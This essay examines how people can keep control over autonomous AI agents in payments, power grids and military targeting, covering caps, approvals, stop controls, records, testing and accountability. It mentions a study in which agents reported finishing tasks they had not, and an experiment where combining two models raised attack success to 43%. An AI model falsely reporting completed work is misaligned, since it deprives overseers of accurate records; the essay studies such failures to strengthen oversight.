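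Baum and colleagues would have her write down four things in advance: the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then looks for patterns in the records. If she finds that students are losing out, she adds her duty to them to the agent's instructions and checks again later.

The weak point is that nobody can foresee every situation. The paper accepts that no list of rules will ever be complete, because a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. It relies on the agent to hand back unfamiliar cases and on people to revise the rules. But an agent may not recognise that a case is unfamiliar, and a revision helps only the next person affected. The leader can offer her students extra meetings next week, but there is no similar remedy for people an agent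 has killed.

Written rules and tidy records can also create an illusion of control if nobody uses them. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents until the agents reliably follow such rules, leave readable records and adopt revisions. They doubt that current agents meet those conditions.

### What people can retain

People need to think through an agent's purpose beforehand, but setting it takes no time once the agent is running. This form of control fails when the purpose leaves something out. An agent told to reconnect as many households as possible after a storm might leave a small hospital until last. Supervisors may also struggle to tell whether an agent still has the right purpose. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical military agent that reorders its priorities, where supervisors can't tell from the outside whether it has responded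 to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

Pre-set limits slow the machine very little, and some work even when nobody foresaw the problem. A cap of £20,000 a day applies whether the cause is a fraudster, a software fault or something new. Limits that depend on a description of the world are weaker. For example, a rule against paying bankrupt companies works only while the list of those companies is up to date.

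Approving actions one by one is slow, so it makes sense to do it only for the few that are irreversible. Five-minute checks on 1,000 actions would take 83 hours, as with the thousand targets above, but checking only the 20 irreversible ones would take less than two. This approach fails when someone sorts the actions wrongly, or when actions that look harmless individually cause harm together. The research leader's agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to six people, with a good reason each time, and the manuscript would no longer be confidential.

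Using a stop control halts useful work as well as harmful work. As in trading, it cannot undo completed actions, and stopping a job halfway can create new problems. The owner therefore has to choose a safe state for each job to stop in, and staff need to practise reaching it.

To see what an agent does, people need separate software to record its actions as it works. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an explanation the agent writes afterwards is no substitute for these records. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which some live agents reported finishing a task when the computer's records showed they had not. Keeping records barely slows the agent, but someone has to find time to read them.

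Records can also omit what an agent never looked at. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a shared map for a group of warships and chooses which ships and aircraft to ask for information. The agent decides where the map has gaps, and an officer looking at the map may not notice any that the agent has missed.

Reversing an action requires a saved copy of the earlier state, or a delay before the action becomes final. Holding every payment for an hour makes payments easy to cancel but delays them all. An action is harder to reverse once others rely on its result. If an agent sends a mistaken report to four other agents, correcting the original leaves four wrong copies, which the other agents may act on before the correction reaches them. Restoring an older version of an agent's memory also discards anything correct it has learned since.

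People can also widen or withdraw an agent's authority. A company might let an agent pay invoices below £200 and raise the limit after three months of good results. The low limit slows the work at first, and withdrawing authority later slows it again because staff must take over. Withdrawal fails if the company has already dismissed the clerks who knew how to do the work.

### One set of limits, three agents

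Here is how the same powers might apply to three hypothetical agents. The first pays invoices, the second operates switches on a local power network, and the third moves surveillance drones.

| | Payment agent | Grid-switching agent | Sensor-tasking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay genuine invoices on time | Restore power after a fault | Watch a stretch of coast |
| Permitted actions | Pay up to £1,000 per invoice, to accounts on file | Operate 12 switches, if a solver predicts no overload | Move three of six drones within a mapped area |
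| Cap | £20,000 a day | Four operations an hour | Six moves an hour |
| Needs individual approval | Larger payments, new accounts | Cutting off anyone who has power, switching on a line after repairs | Leaving the area |
| Who reads the record | A clerk, every evening | A control engineer, every half hour | A watch officer, every ten minutes |
| If someone stops it | Unsent payments wait for a clerk | Switches stay as they are and protective relays keep working | Drones circle at a safe height |
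| Reversal | Ask for the money back | Return the switch to its earlier position | Send the drone back, without the images it missed |
| Authority ends | On 31 March | When the network layout changes | After each 12-hour watch |

The possible damage is roughly the cap multiplied by the time before anyone would notice a problem. The payment agent could misspend £20,000 before the clerk reads the record, or £100,000 if the clerk reads it only once every five working days. The grid agent could make two wrong operations in half an hour, which could cut power to up to 1,000 households if each switch supplies up to 500. The sensor agent could make one bad move before the officer looks, and it can never move more than half the drones.

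Suppose something happens that nobody planned for. A supplier's faulty software sends every invoice twice under different numbers, and the payment agent pays both. The cap limits the loss, and the supplier will probably return the money. On the coast, an enemy sends empty boats north as decoys, and the agent gradually sends all three drones it can move after them. The three it cannot move keep watching the south.

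The power network is more dangerous. A repair crew has changed a connection, but the digital map still shows the old layout. The solver therefore predicts no overload, and the software does not request approval because the map shows no repair on that line. Both safeguards fail because they rely on the same map. Even with a limit of four operations an hour, a single operation could electrocute a worker. Repair crews guard against this by locking switches open and connecting the dead line to earth, which protects them whatever the software does.

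### Why the same design cannot govern a strike

Limiting the number of strikes does not make each strike safe, because a limit of one missile a day still allows that missile to hit a school. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to lethal action, while a decision-support system's false identification does harm only if a person acts on it. The sensor-tasking agent is safer in the same way as a decision-support system, although it influences what the person sees.

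The law of war also requires judgments about each target. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, breaks this duty into four elements. Someone has to gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the law allows an attack on that kind of target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is that target.

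People can do some of this in advance. They can establish that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but as Sari points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), that does not show that a particular vehicle is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which they cannot do without knowing where the target is and what surrounds it.

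The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars, shows what limits set in advance can and cannot control. Its operators launch it into a chosen area, where it searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives at the source of a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. An enemy radar's signal is probably much easier to describe in advance than a person's behaviour, but a match does not show whether civilians are sheltering beside the radar.

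The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would require users to satisfy themselves, when they activate such a weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. It therefore wants strict limits on the types of target, the area and the duration. Sari objects that at activation there is no specific target to verify yet, and sees three ways to handle the judgments that remain:

- The weapon could return control to a person before it strikes. Sari calls this "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack.
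- It could make the judgments itself. Experts widely agree that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
- It could break off whenever civilians or their property might come to harm. This is the easiest to build, but the weapon would often turn back.

The delay in the first option matters little if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. Sari does not think the law forbids every autonomous weapon, and argues that a person can be responsible for the legal assessment without doing every part of it. The campaign group Article 36 wants stricter rules, under which AI could not be the primary basis for a life-and-death decision even when it only recommends the target. But both positions still require a judgment about each target, which a spending cap or map boundary cannot provide.

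### What should testing establish first?

Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented practices for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They found that a successful test reveals less about an agent than about older software. An agent chooses some of its own information, remembers earlier work and may act differently when it repeats a task. They suggest that militaries stop trying to prove broad claims about such systems and establish narrower ones before granting authority:

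- The agent has a defined role in a defined setting, such as proposing how to reassign units in one region.
- Testers have checked the steps it takes as well as its final answer. A sensible-looking plan may depend on a wrong tool call or an action nobody can undo.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take effect.
- Testers have run the same task many times and measured how much the results vary.

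Choosing test cases is difficult too. In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance team, and the other is protecting the main attack, which begins in an hour. A tester who files both moves under "reassign a unit" might test only the harmless one, moving the maintenance team.

Repeated trials are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without breaking a rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that completed 200 such runs a day would break the rule about twice a day. Agents that remember earlier runs are harder to assess because their results are not independent.

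Agents that work as a team need to be tested together as well as individually. In one experiment the paper cites, attacks on either of two models alone produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who combined the models succeeded 43% of the time.

The researchers also want test results to have an expiry date and a named owner. Because memory can change an agent's behaviour without any update, they suggest keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed and giving it and the current version the same sample of live tasks. If their answers start to differ, the owner can reopen the approval.

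Most of these methods come from other fields, and nobody has validated them in military command. The paper identifies human supervision as the largest gap. An agent could pass every test on the list and still be too fast or too confusing for an officer to supervise.

### Separating those who find a target from those who authorise force

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) proposes that the person who finds a target with AI should not also authorise the attack. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, worries that software will put forward one target and filter out the alternatives before a commander sees them. American forces already separate these roles for most fleeting targets. Separating them takes more people and more time, so a small unit might have to use a short pause or a second check instead.

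To limit the delay, The Cove suggests that a unit require a second officer's agreement only when a risk, such as the probability of civilian harm, exceeds a set level, and that it fix in advance how long that officer may take. Many companies similarly separate roles, so that the clerk who adds a supplier cannot also release payments to it.

A second person adds little if both people see only the same highlighted building. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations and other possible targets. The software would also hide its confidence score until an analyst had recorded a first judgment. The officer would then explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because people will tend to approve if approving takes one click and questioning takes five.

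A second agent is not an equivalent safeguard. Agents built on the same model can share its weaknesses, according to research cited by Richard and colleagues, so both may accept the same false report.

### Who answers when the system fails?

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Video showed the driver looking down just before the crash.

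In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish uses this case to explain how the nearest person can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that this one protects the technology's reputation.

A person who takes over from a machine may well make mistakes, but the machine may also have given them misleading signals. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. At the steepest angles the aircraft's computer rejected the sensor readings and the stall warning stopped, so when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model but had not yet reached that aircraft.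 Many news reports focused on the pilots.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had studied the causes for months before the accidents became public. A news story written before such an investigation, about a military strike or a wrongly cancelled benefit, may be less fair to the person who clicked "approve".

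*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a current example, in which a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs and the nurse takes the blame for not noticing. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) offers a psychological explanation. People assign more responsibility to the human because they see the AI as less free to choose.

Limiting reviewers' choices may not change how much responsibility they assign to others. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had an AI system limit people overseeing a task to six, four, two or one possible interventions. The number of interventions did not affect how responsible participants held the AI or its developer.

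Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that commanders must own every authority and risk because an agent cannot answer for anything. That protects the operator, but it is fair to commanders only if they can limit or refuse the system. A commander whose headquarters chose the software, tested it and ordered its use could be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

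Baum and colleagues distinguish having to answer for harm from deserving blame for it. Whoever sets an agent's rules must explain any harm within their area of responsibility, even if the rules were reasonable and nobody could have predicted the harm. If the agent ignored sound rules, its supplier must answer too. Each owes a full account, so neither can avoid giving one by blaming the other. Their theory covers one person supervising agents, and they acknowledge that it needs more work before it can cover an institution.

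That matters for a company board or a government ministry, where dozens of people may have shaped a decision. A board could answer for the payment agent's limits, and a minister for a rule that cuts off benefits, if each had to approve the limits and see the error rates. A signature alone achieves little, as Knight Capital found after its chief executive certified its trading controls.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) favours responsibility that several people share and investigators can trace. In the payment office, the finance director would answer for the £1,000 limit, the supplier for software that exceeded it, and the clerk only for warnings the clerk could see and had time to act on. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* would also make companies strictly liable, so they could not avoid liability by blaming the agent's reasoning.

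### What if a rival accepts no such limits?

A rival without these controls will sometimes act first, and in missile defence that could decide who survives. Talbert accepts that some safeguards must relax when seconds matter. Nichols wants agents that continue a mission within the commander's intent even when nobody can reach the commander. Both are possible when people set the agents' purposes and limits beforehand.

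Individual approval is the control that takes time during the action, though a five-minute approval adds little more than 1% to the time needed for a strike that takes six hours to plan. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt agents over the next few years for logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations. A supply convoy can usually wait for approval, but an agent inside an enemy network may have only moments to act before someone detects it.

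An opponent can also exploit unchecked speed. In a training exercise Talbert describes, AI software monitoring hotel cameras lost a man who lowered his head and wore a simple disguise. An analyst later rewound the video and recognised his walk. Talbert also cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew the attackers' strikes and the attackers lost about half their force. These are anecdotes, but they make it plausible that a force without checks would waste its missiles faster.

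A ruthless rival might still gain an advantage by accepting mistakes that kill civilians, so the argument for limits cannot depend on the careful side always winning. Public utilities, and finance outside trading, face much less pressure to act faster than a rival. A company gains almost nothing by paying its invoices in two seconds instead of holding them for an hour, and a grid operator isn't racing an enemy to restore power.
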